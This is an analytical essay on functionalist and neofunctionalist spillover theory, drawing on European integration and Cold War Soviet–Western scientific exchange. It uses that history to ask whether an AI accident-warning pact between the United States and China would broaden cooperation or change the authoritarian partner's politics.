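# Does narrow technical cooperation with authoritarian states lead to broader political agreement? Functionalist spillover and AI safety pacts

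## What functionalists and neofunctionalists predicted

In international relations, functionalism is the theory that peace grows from international bodies built around specific practical tasks, such as carrying mail or managing a river. David Mitrany gave the theory its best-known statement in his 1943 pamphlet *A Working Peace System*. In 1958, Ernst Haas reworked it into neofunctionalism, a theory of how cooperation in one sector creates pressure, through interest groups and central institutions, for cooperation in others. Scholars call this process spillover, whether it leads to further tasks or to political union.

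Both theories bear on what might follow if two rival states, one a democracy and the other under single-party rule, agreed to warn each other of serious AI accidents. This is roughly the purpose of the incident channel that Washington announced after the US–China summit of September 2026. The agreement might produce only the warnings, or the two states might find that they need a common definition of an accident, then common tests, then inspectors. Some people go further and hope that the habit of working together will soften the authoritarian partner's politics. Such hopes have a long history that includes the work of Mitrany and Haas, though neither quite promised that result.

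### Mitrany's argument

Mitrany thought of the state as a security system that society had outgrown. People depended on one another across borders, so a system of armed states had come to threaten the life it existed to protect. *David Mitrany and South-East Europe* (Ashworth, 2006) connects this view with Mitrany's research on the Balkan governments of the First World War, where the functional character of wartime administration interested him.

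A *Bibliography* of Mitrany's papers traces the pamphlet to a Foreign Office memorandum of January 1941, "Territorial, ideological or functional international organisation?", whose title lists the options he saw. He favoured the functional option because he saw problems with the other two. He thought a federation of territories would be hard to set up and would reproduce the problem of state security on a larger scale. A union of the like-minded, such as the federation of democracies that some of his contemporaries wanted, would create a new frontier between two camps.

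In the functionalist argument, governments pick a need that people on both sides of a border share and create a body to meet it, with only the powers the task requires. The task also determines membership, so railways call for a continental authority and shipping for one that spans oceans. Governments hand over the running of one service without having to renounce sovereignty in principle or concede that a rival's political system is as good as their own. The service's workers, suppliers and users help to manage it because they know it best. If the arrangement succeeds, governments add another, at whatever pace their populations will accept. Mitrany could point to solid precedents such as the Universal Postal Union, which had moved letters across frontiers since the 1870s.

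Habits and loyalties would change last. Mitrany reasoned that people grow attached to whatever meets their needs, so international services would slowly draw support away from nationalism. Ashworth adds that a government that no longer managed these services itself would find it harder to mobilize its economy for total war.

Mitrany expected more shared tasks, weaker nationalism and fewer wars. He did not argue that sharing a postal service with a democracy would turn a dictatorship into one. His method, if it works, works because no state has to convert another to its political system.

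Mitrany (1948) was also modest about his approach in *The Functional Approach to World Organization*: "I do not represent a theory. I represent an anxiety." But he set no timetable and named no result that would count as failure. Ruggie and three colleagues (2008) similarly argue in *Beyond the nation state*, their introduction to a reissue of one of Haas's books, that Mitrany was much less explicit than Haas about the outcome he predicted. A French reassessment, *Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international*, contains a harsher complaint, that Mitrany put too much faith in common needs and ended up implying that experts could settle political conflicts by debate.

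An AI warning agreement fits the first half of Mitrany's argument, about shared needs, better than the second, about loyalty. Both governments have a use for the warnings. But Mitrany expected loyalty to grow from services that ordinary people use. Only a handful of officials use a warning line, and they don't need it when things go well, so the public seems unlikely to become attached to it.

### Haas and the three kinds of spillover

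Haas (1958), in *Uniting Of Europe*, worked from one case, the European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC), in which six west European states had placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority. He kept Mitrany's interest in technical management and small steps but differed from him in several ways, as Niemann and Schmitter (2009) explain in *Neofunctionalism*. He studied a region rather than the world, and focused on the attitudes of elites rather than those of the public. He also thought that a central institution, once it existed, would push for more integration on its own account, whereas Mitrany let the task determine the organization.

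Haas defined political integration as the process by which political actors in several countries shift their "loyalties, expectations and political activities" to a new centre, whose institutions have or demand jurisdiction over the existing states. The process ends in a new political community on top of the old ones. Leon Lindberg, who studied the European Economic Community (EEC) a few years later, left both loyalties and the new community out of his definition. In his version, governments give up the desire and the ability to make policy separately, and political actors shift their expectations and activities to the new centre. Lindberg also gave the standard definition of spillover in *The Political Dynamics of European Economic Integration* (1963), in which an action taken for some goal creates a situation where only further action can secure that goal, which in turn creates a need for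 more.

Later writers distinguished functional, political and cultivated spillover. Coal and steel, with the transport that carries them, can illustrate all of these.

The first kind of spillover, functional spillover, occurs when cooperation in one area requires cooperation in another. For example, member states may abolish tariffs on coal and steel, but a steelmaker that buys coal from another member state still has to ship it by rail. If the national railways charge foreign freight more than domestic freight, the higher rates act like a tariff. Governments that want the common market in coal to work must then deal with freight rates, which they had not agreed to manage jointly.

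Political spillover needs people who act on the problem. The steelmaker, its competitors and the unions notice that decisions about their industry are now made in Luxembourg, the seat of the ECSC, so they move part of their lobbying there. Having gained from the common market in coal, they press their own governments for common rules on transport. Haas concentrated on these groups. Lindberg paid more attention to civil servants. Thousands of them were in constant contact through the EEC's working groups and sub-committees, and he argued that they got into the habit of looking for European answers. The literature calls this process *engrenage*, the meshing of gears.

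In cultivated spillover, the central institution pushes for wider cooperation. The High Authority, the ECSC's executive, has its own reasons to want a larger role. It might commission a study of what the freight rates cost, bring the railways and their customers together, and offer a package in which one government yields on rail charges and gains something elsewhere. Haas contrasted this with two poorer kinds of bargain, in which the parties either agree only to what the least willing one will accept (the "lowest common denominator") or split the difference. With a mediator, they can do better by swapping concessions in related fields until each feels that it has gained and the joint task has grown. Haas called this "upgrading common interests".

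Governments can relieve functional pressure either by sharing control of transport or by giving up on the common market in coal. They choose to share control because firms, unions and ECSC officials have all come to want it by then. In 1958 Haas thought this sequence was almost automatic, and he expected a political community in Europe before the Rome Treaty's twelve-year transition ended. He later withdrew the claim and called the theory obsolete.

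Haas's *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964) applied the theory to a worldwide body, the International Labour Organization (ILO), whose member states send delegates from employers, workers and governments. Spillover now had several distinct steps. Political actors develop a new goal, then mobilize elites in neighbouring fields; a secretariat promotes the project and monitors what members do; and private groups and the secretariat together exploit unanticipated support. An outside shock, a change of leaders or a burst of nationalism could stop the process, which Haas did not call irreversible.

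Ruggie recounts that Haas credited the ILO with a meaningful body of labour law but found that it could not overcome the politics of its member governments. Workers, employers and governments lacked common aims, so the staff had little room to lead, and the three groups settled on what the political scientist Robert Cox called the "lowest common denominator of neutral technical services". The ILO had a permanent secretariat, a long history and seats for private groups, none of which an AI warning line would have at the start.

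### The conditions for spillover

Haas (1961), in *International Integration*, asked whether the integration techniques used in Luxembourg, Paris and Brussels would work in Accra, Bangkok and Cairo, or at the United Nations. In his theory, the answer depends on background conditions, some of which are missing to varying degrees between a democracy and a one-party state.

One condition is a plural society, in which many groups pursue different interests and governments have to respond. Rosamond (2005), in *The uniting of Europe and the foundation of EU studies*, stresses that Haas never assumed that all societies were plural. Haas hypothesized that plural societies would be more likely to integrate. One-party states partly meet this condition, because their ministries, provinces and companies also want different things and fight over them.

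But Haas's theory also required those groups to be independent, free to organize across borders and to press their own governments for more cooperation. One-party states fall well short of this requirement. When the Soviet Union rejoined the ILO in 1954, Western employers objected to sitting beside Soviet factory managers as fellow "employers", because the state had appointed them. An AI company under one-party rule may well profit from common safety rules, and may tell its ministry so, but it cannot campaign against the party's line or keep up a foreign alliance the party disapproves of. Only groups on the other side could then drive political spillover.

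A central body with its own authority is also missing, though for a different reason. One-party rule does not prevent two rivals from creating one, but a simple warning agreement consists only of two offices and a communication line between them, so it has no central staff to cultivate further cooperation. Even a proper secretariat might struggle. In later work, which Ruggie summarizes, Haas listed conditions that allow an international organization to learn and expand, including budgetary autonomy, professional staff and the absence of major political divisions among the members.

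The remaining condition is similar politics. Niemann and Schmitter defend neofunctionalism against many of its critics, but they accept that it presumes democracies with developed, diversified economies. They also find that early work assumed an "end of ideology", in which increasingly prosperous societies would pursue wealth and lose interest in nationalist, socialist or religious ideals. A ruling party with an official ideology does not fit that assumption, even if it also pursues wealth.

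This last condition is awkward for anyone who hopes that technical cooperation will liberalize a partner. Haas considered similar politics one of the causes of integration, so expecting a safety pact to produce similar politics reverses his theory. He did leave some room for values to change. In a late essay that Rosamond quotes, Haas describes actors who rethink their values when they fail to get what they want. But those actors work through whatever means "the prevailing democratic order" allows them, and an authoritarian partner lacks such an order.

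An AI safety pact with an authoritarian state would still create pressure to cooperate on related technical questions. A promise to report AI accidents is of little use until both sides mean the same thing by "accident", and engineers who receive a warning will want to know how the sender established the cause. These needs arise under any regime, but authoritarian states lack the people who, in Haas's account, turn them into demands that governments find hard to refuse. A careful neofunctionalist would therefore predict some growth into neighbouring technical subjects for as long as both governments find it convenient, but would not expect the process to sustain itself.

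### Objections, and a later theory about experts

Stanley Hoffmann, a scholar of international relations at Harvard, doubted that spillover would go very far even among democracies. He distinguished "low politics", meaning economic and social coordination, from "high politics", meaning security, status and national independence, where states guard their control. He argued that success in low politics would have little or no effect on high politics. He saw Charles de Gaulle's insistence on French sovereignty as typical of how governments act when cooperation reaches something they regard as vital. Haas replied that the line between the two was less clear than Hoffmann claimed, and that Europeans would cross it.

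Both men can be partly right, which is a problem for AI pacts. If no firm line separates low from high politics, cooperation may spread from low to high, but rivalry can also spread from high to low, and a matter that engineers consider routine can quickly become a question of national security. AI accidents are close to high politics from the start, because warning a rival that a model has escaped its controls also reveals what the model can do.

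In *Functionalism and World Politics* (1966), the political scientist James Patrick Sewell tested functionalism on the World Bank and the United Nations' other development lenders. These should have been favorable cases for Mitrany's theory, because lending for dams and railways is technical and the Bank's charter forbids it to consider a borrower's political character. Sewell largely rejected the functionalist account, finding that politics explained more of how these bodies had developed than functionalists allowed. For example, the Bank's work expanded in 1960 with the International Development Association, its arm for cheap loans, but a political contest drove the expansion. Poorer states had spent the 1950s campaigning for a United Nations fund that would lend on easy terms. The richer states responded by creating the Association and placing it under the Bank, where they held most of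 the votes.

Mitrany's experts run a service, whereas the experts in a later theory change how a government understands its own interests. They form an epistemic community, a network of professionals who share beliefs about what causes a problem, how to test claims about it and what to do, and who carry those beliefs into their governments. John Ruggie introduced the concept to the field in 1975, in a journal issue he edited with Haas, and Haas's son Peter developed it.

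Peter Haas's main case was the Mediterranean. In 1976 governments around the sea, including those of Israel, Egypt and Lebanon, signed the Barcelona Convention against marine pollution, and Libya signed in January 1977. In 1980 they extended their commitments from dumping and oil spills to pollution from the land, which cost more to control. Haas gave much of the credit to ecologists and marine scientists who advised governments or worked inside them.

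This is the most promising mechanism for a pact between a democracy and a one-party state because the experts need only access to officials, not a free press or the right to lobby. But such a network mostly spreads beliefs about causes, for instance that a certain discharge kills fish or that a certain way of training a model is dangerous. Libya accepted the marine science and remained a dictatorship. Nothing in the mechanism guarantees that ideas will flow from the democracy to the other state, either.

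### The possible outcomes

Spillover was always one of several possible outcomes, and Philippe Schmitter, a student of Haas, set out the others in "A Revised Theory of Regional Integration" (1970). He asked whether a joint arrangement covers more subjects or fewer after a crisis or renegotiation, and whether its common institutions have more authority or less.

| Schmitter's outcome | Subjects covered | Authority of common institutions |
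|---|---|---|
| Spillover | More | More |
| Spill-around | More | About the same |
| Build-up | About the same | More |
| Retrenchment | Fewer | More |
| Muddle-about | More | Less |
| Spillback | Fewer | Less |
| Encapsulation | About the same | About the same |

Rivals seldom give a common institution much authority, so most of what people loosely call spillover between them would be spill-around in Schmitter's scheme, meaning that the agenda grows but each government stays as free as before. His two questions also leave out the content of the cooperation, the values of the parties and disputes that arise elsewhere. Those matter a great deal for pacts with authoritarian states, and judging such a pact means looking for each of the following.

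- Widening: the agreement or its successors come to cover more subjects. The evidence is in treaty texts, annexes and agendas.
- Value convergence: the parties come to hold more similar political values, such as views on rights, censorship or accountable government. The evidence is in what each state does at home, in its laws, courts and prisons.
- Encapsulation: the agreement keeps working within its original limits. If the purpose was to prevent accidents, this may be all that anyone needed.
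- Reverse spillover: the cooperation spreads the authoritarian partner's norms, for instance through a shared standard or a joint declaration written in its terms.
- Capture by rivalry: one side suspends the agreement, narrows it or uses it as leverage because of a dispute about something else. The usual result is spillback, a loss of scope or authority.

An agreement can fit more than one of these descriptions over time, and it can expand for a decade before an unrelated dispute ends it.

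The distinction between widening and value convergence matters most, because people often cite the first as evidence of the second. Two governments could add ten annexes to an AI accident agreement while one of them continued to jail its critics. A country can also liberalize for domestic reasons while its agreements with rivals stay narrow. Crediting a pact with value convergence would require showing that values changed and how the pact changed them.

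## The European Coal and Steel Community and what followed it

Haas built his theory on western Europe, where nearly all of his conditions for spillover held. If cooperation spread only with difficulty there, it should spread even less easily between rivals. The European record gives some support to Haas in some decades and to his critics in others.

### Coal, steel and a common army

Spillover cannot explain the founding of the European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC), because no joint institution yet existed for it to start from. In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed that France and West Germany place their coal and steel under a common authority. Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands joined them in signing the treaty in April 1951. Jean Monnet, who ran French economic planning, had conceived the scheme as a way to prevent another war. Ruggie, Katzenstein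 and colleagues (2005) point out in *Transformations in World Politics* that any such war would have needed coal and steel. Both industries were also in decline, so governments had painful costs to share. France wanted some control over the Ruhr's coal, West Germany wanted an end to Allied controls there, and the United States backed the plan. The ECSC was therefore a political settlement from the start, carried out through technical tasks.

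The next attempt at integration failed. In October 1950, with the Korean War under way and the United States pressing for West German rearmament, the French prime minister René Pleven proposed a European army that would include German soldiers. The same six governments signed a treaty for a European Defence Community in 1952 and drew up plans for a political community to accompany it. In August 1954 the French National Assembly refused to ratify the treaty, which Gaullists and Communists both opposed, and the plans for a political community collapsed too. West Germany rearmed within NATO instead.

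Critics of Haas have often cited this episode. The Japanese political scientist Takehiko Kamo, whom the study *E.B・ハースの統合論* quotes, concluded that the politics of welfare does not easily displace the politics of defence, and that the gap between them may be too wide to bridge. But the army was a poor test of spillover, because governments had thought of it before the ECSC opened and no steelmaker needed a joint army to sell steel. Only governments had pushed for the plan, so when one parliament refused to approve it, no firms or unions had a reason to rescue it. Haas himself came to think that joint defence was less likely to spill over than a common market.

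### The Treaty of Rome

In 1955 the six foreign ministers met at Messina to look for a new start. In March 1957 their governments signed the Rome treaties, which created the European Economic Community and Euratom, an agency for atomic energy. Haas considered this the clearest case of spillover. In his account, firms, unions and parties had come to expect more than an authority for two industries could deliver, so they extended their demands to the whole economy. He traced Euratom partly to the ECSC's inability to resolve a fuel crisis.

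The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, who has done the most to challenge this account, argues in *The European Constitutional Compromise and the neofunctionalist legacy* (2005) that Haas described nearly the reverse of what happened. Integration soon stalled in transport and nuclear energy, the neighbouring sectors that Monnet favoured, where pressure from coal and steel should have produced the strongest growth. In 1985 the European Court of Justice was still finding that governments had failed to adopt the common transport policy that the Rome treaty required. A general common market succeeded instead, although Monnet disliked the idea so much that he begged the Belgian and Dutch foreign ministers and the German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, to drop it.

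Moravcsik's explanation starts with trade. After the war, industrial countries increasingly sold manufactured goods to one another instead of exchanging them for raw materials from poorer countries. Most of this shift happened well before the EEC had finished cutting its tariffs, so the EEC cannot have caused it. German and Dutch exporters wanted open markets, and their governments negotiated for them. The EEC's institutions were also less centralized than those of the ECSC, which fits poorly with a theory in which authority accumulates.

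This evidence counts against the claim that functional spillover from coal led to the common market. It counts less against the weaker claim that the ECSC gave officials and lobbyists some practice in working together, but that claim is much harder to test and would not have justified Haas's confidence.

### De Gaulle's boycott

For several years, Haas's forecast of a European political community seemed to be coming true. Niemann and Schmitter note that the customs union was ahead of schedule and the common agricultural policy was taking shape.

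In 1965 the European Commission, the EEC's executive, tried cultivated spillover almost exactly as Haas had described it. France wanted a permanent way to pay for the farm policy. The Commission offered one on the condition that the Community get an independent income and its parliament get more power over the budget. The treaty was also about to introduce majority voting on more subjects. Charles de Gaulle, who wanted the farm money without the loss of control, withdrew his ministers from the Council and kept them away for about six months.

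French farmers behaved roughly as neofunctionalists would expect. They had come to depend on the common policy, and their main union urged its members to vote against de Gaulle in the presidential election of December 1965, in which he was forced into a second round. This political spillover probably helped to bring France back, but it did not settle the dispute over majority voting. *Theory and practice of regional integration* describes the Luxembourg compromise of January 1966 as an agreement to disagree. France maintained that no majority could outvote a state whose important national interests were at stake, and its partners did not accept this. In practice, governments avoided outvoting one another for years afterwards.

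Haas conceded that "De Gaulle has proved us wrong." He had assumed an "end of ideology", and so had not allowed for a leader who would risk economic gains for national independence. In a new preface to *The Uniting of Europe* in 1968, he added what he called the "dramatic political actor" to the theory. This helped the theory explain leaders like de Gaulle but weakened its predictions, because neofunctionalists had no way of predicting when such a leader would appear or how much damage he would do.

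### Haas declares the theory obsolescent

De Gaulle resigned in 1969, but integration did not recover its earlier pace. Growth slowed and unemployment rose in the 1970s, and governments became defensive. Critics whom Niemann and Schmitter discuss began to suspect that spillover worked only while every member could expect to gain.

In 1975 Haas published *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory*. Jensen's textbook account, *Neo-functionalism*, quotes Haas's complaint that the theory's prognoses were worse than its diagnoses, so that "patients die when they should recover" and others recover despite all the signs. Haas blamed much of the disappointment on a failure to allow for changes in what people want. Groups that had once linked their interests to integration could develop other interests, or values whose effect on integration was less certain.

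In *Turbulent fields and the theory of regional integration*, Haas (1976) listed three assumptions that had fit governments' earlier behavior but mostly had not fit it since 1968. He had assumed that integration would end in a definable set of institutions, that governments would put regional partners ahead of outsiders when the two conflicted, and that they would make decisions piecemeal. The response to the oil crisis of 1973–74 went against the second assumption, as most of the Community's members joined an energy agency led by the United States while France stayed out.

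Rosamond thinks readers have been too quick to treat Haas's 1975 essay as the end of his theory, since his early work already allowed for actors who change their minds. This is fair to Haas, but a theory that allows interests to shift either toward or away from cooperation no longer predicts that cooperation will grow.

Integration continued through the courts during the stagnation. In two 1960s rulings, the European Court of Justice had held that individuals could rely on Community law in national courts and that Community law overrode conflicting national law. This gave traders a reason to sue. National judges sent questions to the Court, and its answers extended Community law further than governments had planned. Even Moravcsik accepts that the evidence on the Court has consistently favoured the neofunctionalists, though he warns against generalizing from it to the Community as a whole.

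### The single market

Integration revived in the mid-1980s. The Commission under Jacques Delors published a list of some 300 measures to remove the remaining barriers to trade by 1992. Large European companies lobbied for the programme because national rules divided their home market, while their American and Japanese competitors had large home markets. The Single European Act of 1986 introduced majority voting for most of the measures, which allowed them to pass despite the kind of objections from individual governments that the Luxembourg compromise had protected.

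All three kinds of spillover are visible in this period. Political spillover came from the companies and cultivated spillover from Delors. Jensen illustrates functional spillover with workplace health and safety, where differing national standards obstructed trade, so governments that had wanted only a market ended up accepting common rules on working conditions. Niemann and Schmitter find a stronger case in border control. Once people could cross internal frontiers without checks, each country depended on how its neighbours guarded the external ones, which led governments to work together on visas, asylum and policing. These subjects are close to the core of sovereignty, so cooperation had crossed the line Hoffmann drew between low and high politics.

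The single currency followed in 1999. Growing cross-border trade had made exchange-rate swings more costly, so one can read the euro as functional spillover too. Ruggie and colleagues report that the euro became known as the "mother of all spillovers". But they also give a large role to German reunification, an outside shock that made other governments anxious to bind Germany to its neighbours. They conclude, in a borrowed phrase, that Haas had been "wrong about being wrong".

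### Bargains between governments

Moravcsik explains the whole sequence differently, with a theory he calls liberal intergovernmentalism. Governments first work out what they want, mostly by listening to their own producers as the world economy changes. They then bargain, and the result reflects their relative power. Finally, they give limited authority to common institutions so that each can trust the others to keep the bargain. Officials in Brussels may be active throughout, but that does not prove they caused a negotiation to succeed.

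Other scholars have treated the farm policy's overproduction and huge subsidies as unintended consequences that trapped governments. Moravcsik replies that governments knew what would happen and chose it anyway, because lower subsidies were unpopular, particularly in Germany. He finds almost no case in which the Commission or parliament pushed a major bargain beyond what governments would have agreed on their own. The main exception he allows is parts of Delors's single market.

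In his 1998 book *The Choice for Europe*, Moravcsik argued that de Gaulle acted more to benefit French farmers and industry than to pursue national grandeur. Robert Lieshout and two colleagues checked his references in 2004 and argued that many did not support the claim. The appendix to *Is Liberal Intergovernmentalism Regressive?* (2019) revisited the dispute using de Gaulle's memoirs and several biographies. The motives of de Gaulle, whose actions upset Haas's theory, therefore remain contested.

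Neofunctionalists also object that Moravcsik looks mainly at treaty negotiations and misses what happens between them. A government may enter negotiations with a clear national interest, but the firms that shaped that interest have spent ten years adapting to common rules, and the courts have ruled out some of the government's options. Niemann and Schmitter add that neither de Gaulle nor Margaret Thatcher stopped the Community from taking on more tasks in the long run. In his last essays, Haas found the dispute puzzling because he thought Moravcsik shared his core assumptions.

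Moravcsik reasonably objects that scholars criticized neofunctionalism whenever integration stagnated and rediscovered it whenever integration advanced, which does not test the theory. The most defensible reading is probably that governments made the large bargains, and that earlier bargains increasingly shaped what they wanted from the next one. The influence of earlier bargains was weakest in the 1950s, when the common institutions were new. A first agreement between rivals would be at the same early stage, so its growth would depend mainly on whether each government had its own reasons to want more cooperation.

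### The euro crisis and the voters

In 2005 Moravcsik thought the European Union had reached a stable settlement that functional pressures were unlikely to upset. The euro crisis began about five years later. Erik Jones, Daniel Kelemen and Sophie Meunier explained it in "Failing Forward?" (2016) by combining liberal intergovernmentalism with neofunctionalism. Governments with different interests agree on the least that all of them can accept, so they build something incomplete. The gaps cause a crisis, and the crisis forces them to add another piece, which is again the least they can agree on.

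The euro fits this pattern. Its members shared a currency and a central bank, but they had no common bank supervisor and no fund to support a government that lost the confidence of lenders. After Greece and then other members got into trouble, the euro countries created a permanent rescue fund in 2012 and put large banks under the European Central Bank's supervision in 2014. They still could not agree on common insurance for bank deposits.

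An incomplete AI agreement could fail in the same way, for instance if a warning arrived and neither side could verify it. But euro members repaired their arrangement largely because they feared the cost of leaving. Two governments that share only a warning line would lose almost nothing by letting it lapse, so a failure might just as easily end their cooperation.

Repeated rescues also wore down support among the public, whom Haas had mostly left out of his theory. He and Lindberg relied on what the literature calls a permissive consensus, in which voters paid little attention and left decisions to elites. Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks, in *Postfunctionalist theory of European integration*, argue that this gave way to a "constraining dissensus". Once integration touches on who belongs to the community and who governs it, parties can win votes by opposing it, and the dispute moves from interest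 groups to elections and referendums. Economic gains then count for less with people who feel that their nation is at stake. French and Dutch voters rejected a European constitution in 2005, and British voters chose to leave the Union in 2016. Hooghe and Marks see no compelling reason why the pattern should apply only to Europe.

Haas expected loyalties to shift towards the new European institutions, but Hooghe and Marks find that wider cooperation can revive national loyalties that were dormant while the agenda drew little public interest.

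### Why Europe cannot show that cooperation creates shared values

All six founders of the ECSC were already democracies. They relied on the United States for their security, and from the start they shared a court that could rule against any of them. Political values had changed most in West Germany and Italy, through military defeat, occupation and new constitutions, before the six countries pooled their coal and steel. France and Germany had recently been enemies, so the ECSC is good evidence that former enemies can learn to work together, but not that cooperation makes a dictatorship more liberal, because no dictatorship took part.

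Haas's condition that members have similar politics already counted against including a dictatorship. He thought totalitarian elites might integrate quite well with one another, as he believed the Soviet bloc was beginning to do, but would be difficult to integrate with open societies.

The Community's treatment of its authoritarian neighbours is more informative. Franco's Spain asked for an association in 1962 and got a trade agreement in 1970, but Spain did not become a member until 1986, when it had been a democracy for years. Greece had an association agreement from 1961, and the Community froze most of it after the colonels seized power in 1967. Both countries wanted to join, and the prospect of membership probably strengthened their democrats because the Community could withhold it until they changed. An AI safety agreement offers no comparable reward, and withholding accident warnings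 until a partner liberalized would defeat their purpose.

Even full membership did not guarantee that a state would keep sharing the other members' values. Hungary joined in 2004 as a democracy, subject to the shared court and laws, and its officials took part in the constant meetings that Lindberg had thought so important. After 2010, Viktor Orbán's governments weakened the country's courts and independent media, and in 2022 the European Parliament declared that Hungary could no longer be considered a full democracy.

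## Soviet–Western scientific exchange and the Helsinki Final Act

The Soviet Union is the most favorable case for the view that limited cooperation can change an authoritarian state. It began a formal exchange of scientists and students with the United States in 1958, signed the Helsinki Final Act, which included human rights commitments, in 1975, let American seismologists work near its main nuclear test site in 1986, and held partly free elections in 1989. Unlike Western European integration, which began among democracies, this cooperation involved a one-party state whose politics became more liberal.

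The dates fit two explanations equally well. Contact may have built trust that led to reform, or a failing economy may have forced the Soviet leaders to change course, with the contacts making little difference.

### The exchanges

In January 1958 the American diplomat William Lacy and the Soviet ambassador, Georgi Zarubin, signed an agreement on cultural, technical and educational exchanges. The National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004) recounts that Moscow gave priority to technology and Washington to culture and information, so American officials often withheld approval for technical visits until Moscow accepted cultural ones. From the start, American officials also hoped that Soviet engineers who saw American achievements would help Soviet society slowly become more like America's.

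Few people took part in Soviet–Western academic exchanges. In 1959 the American and Soviet academies of science agreed to send about 20 scientists each way in the first year. Their programme peaked in the mid-1970s at 167 person-months in each direction, or about 14 people working abroad for a full year. A separate exchange of graduate students and young teachers never allowed more than 50 a year, though Richmond (2011), a retired American diplomat, counts more than a thousand participants over three decades. The historian Robert Byrnes estimated in *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* that perhaps 3,000 scholars and graduate students from all Western countries had studied in the Soviet Union in those years, and about as many Soviets in the West. By comparison, American universities had some 150,000 foreign students in 1974–75 alone.

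A small exchange could still have mattered if it influenced people who later gained power, but the careers of a few participants are weak evidence that it did. Aleksandr Yakovlev, who spent 1958–59 at Columbia University, later became the Politburo member most closely associated with glasnost, Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness. But he spent many of the years in between running party propaganda and writing harsh books about the United States, and another Soviet student at Columbia that year, Oleg Kalugin, was a KGB officer. Moscow chose its participants, mostly in science and technology, according to what the state needed, and anyone it trusted enough to send abroad already had a better chance than most of rising.

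The timing of the exchanges also counts against the view that they improved political relations. Byrnes found that the number of people exchanged tended to follow political relations by about two years, and he concluded that the exchanges reflected changes in the relationship more than they caused them. When Moscow put the captured U-2 pilot Francis Gary Powers on trial in 1960, it also expelled six Western exchange participants.

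Scientific cooperation widened during the détente of the early 1970s. At the Moscow summit in May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed agreements on space, health, the environment, and science and technology. The science and technology agreement alone produced 11 working groups, according to Carey's *Science, Technology and Superpowers*, a review of a later evaluation. Carey thought the evaluation left open whether the results were encouraging or disappointing. By the middle of the decade, the two countries had 11 separate agreements on scientific and technical subjects. The National Research Council attributes this expansion to Henry Kissinger, who wanted visible proof of détente. A theory of spillover would require pressure from the earlier exchanges to have produced the expansion, but there is little sign that it did, although scientists welcomed the result.

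Governments also cut back scientific exchange when political relations worsened. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Washington let the general exchange agreement expire. In January 1980, Moscow exiled the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov to the city of Gorky, and in response the US National Academy of Sciences suspended joint symposia and new projects with Soviet institutions until 1985. The Reagan administration let the 1972 science agreement lapse in 1982, after Poland's government declared martial law. Political rivalry curtailed the exchange but did not end it. Individual scientists continued to visit each other throughout, and the two academies opened private talks on arms control.

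The National Research Council nevertheless concludes that scientific cooperation "undoubtedly contributed to the eventual unraveling of the Soviet Union." It argues that Soviet visitors saw open research and peer review in the West, and later personal computers on ordinary desks, and came to doubt that central planning could compete. This is plausible, but the Council belongs to the academy that ran the exchanges, and it offers examples without a comparison. The doubts it describes were also largely about economic performance. Visitors may have helped spread the news of Soviet decline, in which case the decline itself was still a major cause of the collapse.

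### Pugwash

Scientists also met outside the official exchanges. In 1957, two years after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein published a manifesto against nuclear war, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War gathered in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The Pugwash conferences that followed were track two talks (unofficial discussions among experts), often held with their governments' knowledge. Participants could explore ideas that diplomats could not safely raise, then brief officials at home.

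The political scientist Matthew Evangelista has done the most to argue that such meetings influenced Soviet policy. His lecture *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023) reproduces a 1972 Soviet assessment in which the physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov traced six treaties to Pugwash proposals. The six included the partial test ban of 1963 and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted missile defences. The ABM Treaty is the most interesting because Soviet leaders at first saw nothing wrong with defending their cities. American scientists spent years explaining to Soviet colleagues that each side would answer the other's defences by building more missiles.

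Millionshchikov was a leading Soviet participant in Pugwash and was reporting to the academy that sponsored it, so he had reason to be generous. Kraft (2018), in a history of Pugwash, cautions that scholars still know remarkably little about the impact of such groups. Shared training also doesn't guarantee agreement. Kai-Henrik Barth recounted in Physics Today in 1998 that when American and Soviet experts met in 1959 to discuss detecting underground tests, they interpreted the same seismic data along national lines.

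Even if Millionshchikov was right about all six treaties, they were about weapons, so the Soviet Union could sign and comply with them all without freeing a prisoner or allowing an independent newspaper.

### Seismometers near Semipalatinsk

The dispute of 1959 was still unresolved 25 years later. The 1963 treaty had banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and a treaty signed in 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Supporters of a complete ban had to show that outsiders could detect even small explosions and tell them apart from earthquakes. Opponents in the United States claimed that the Soviets could muffle a test by a factor of 300 by conducting it in a huge cavern. The Soviet government suspected that American demands for on-site inspections were a cover for spying.

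Geology made it hard even to check the 150-kiloton limit. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from the strength of the waves it sends through the earth, using a formula that van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give in this general form:

M = A + B log q + bias correction

Here M is the seismic magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants derived from explosions of known size. The correction allows for differences in rock. The hot rock under the Nevada test site absorbs much of the signal, while the colder rock under the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, carries it well. A formula based on Nevada therefore overestimates the yield of Soviet tests. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton device in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. With too small a correction, a Soviet test within the limit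 would appear to exceed it. The Reagan administration did accuse Moscow of "likely" violations.

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear testing in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same, but Reagan declined. That autumn Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, suggested that scientists set up their own monitoring without waiting for governments. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), who all took part, describe what followed in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed jointly run seismic stations around both countries' test sites. Velikhov spent a weekend obtaining official approval and then signed an agreement.

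American seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July with their equipment. They and their Soviet colleagues set up three stations around the test site, placing seismometers first on the surface and later in boreholes about 100 metres deep, away from surface noise. They chose instruments that recorded higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally used, because small explosions are easier to tell from earthquakes at those frequencies. They also set off chemical explosions of known size to measure how well the local rock carried the signal, which was in dispute.

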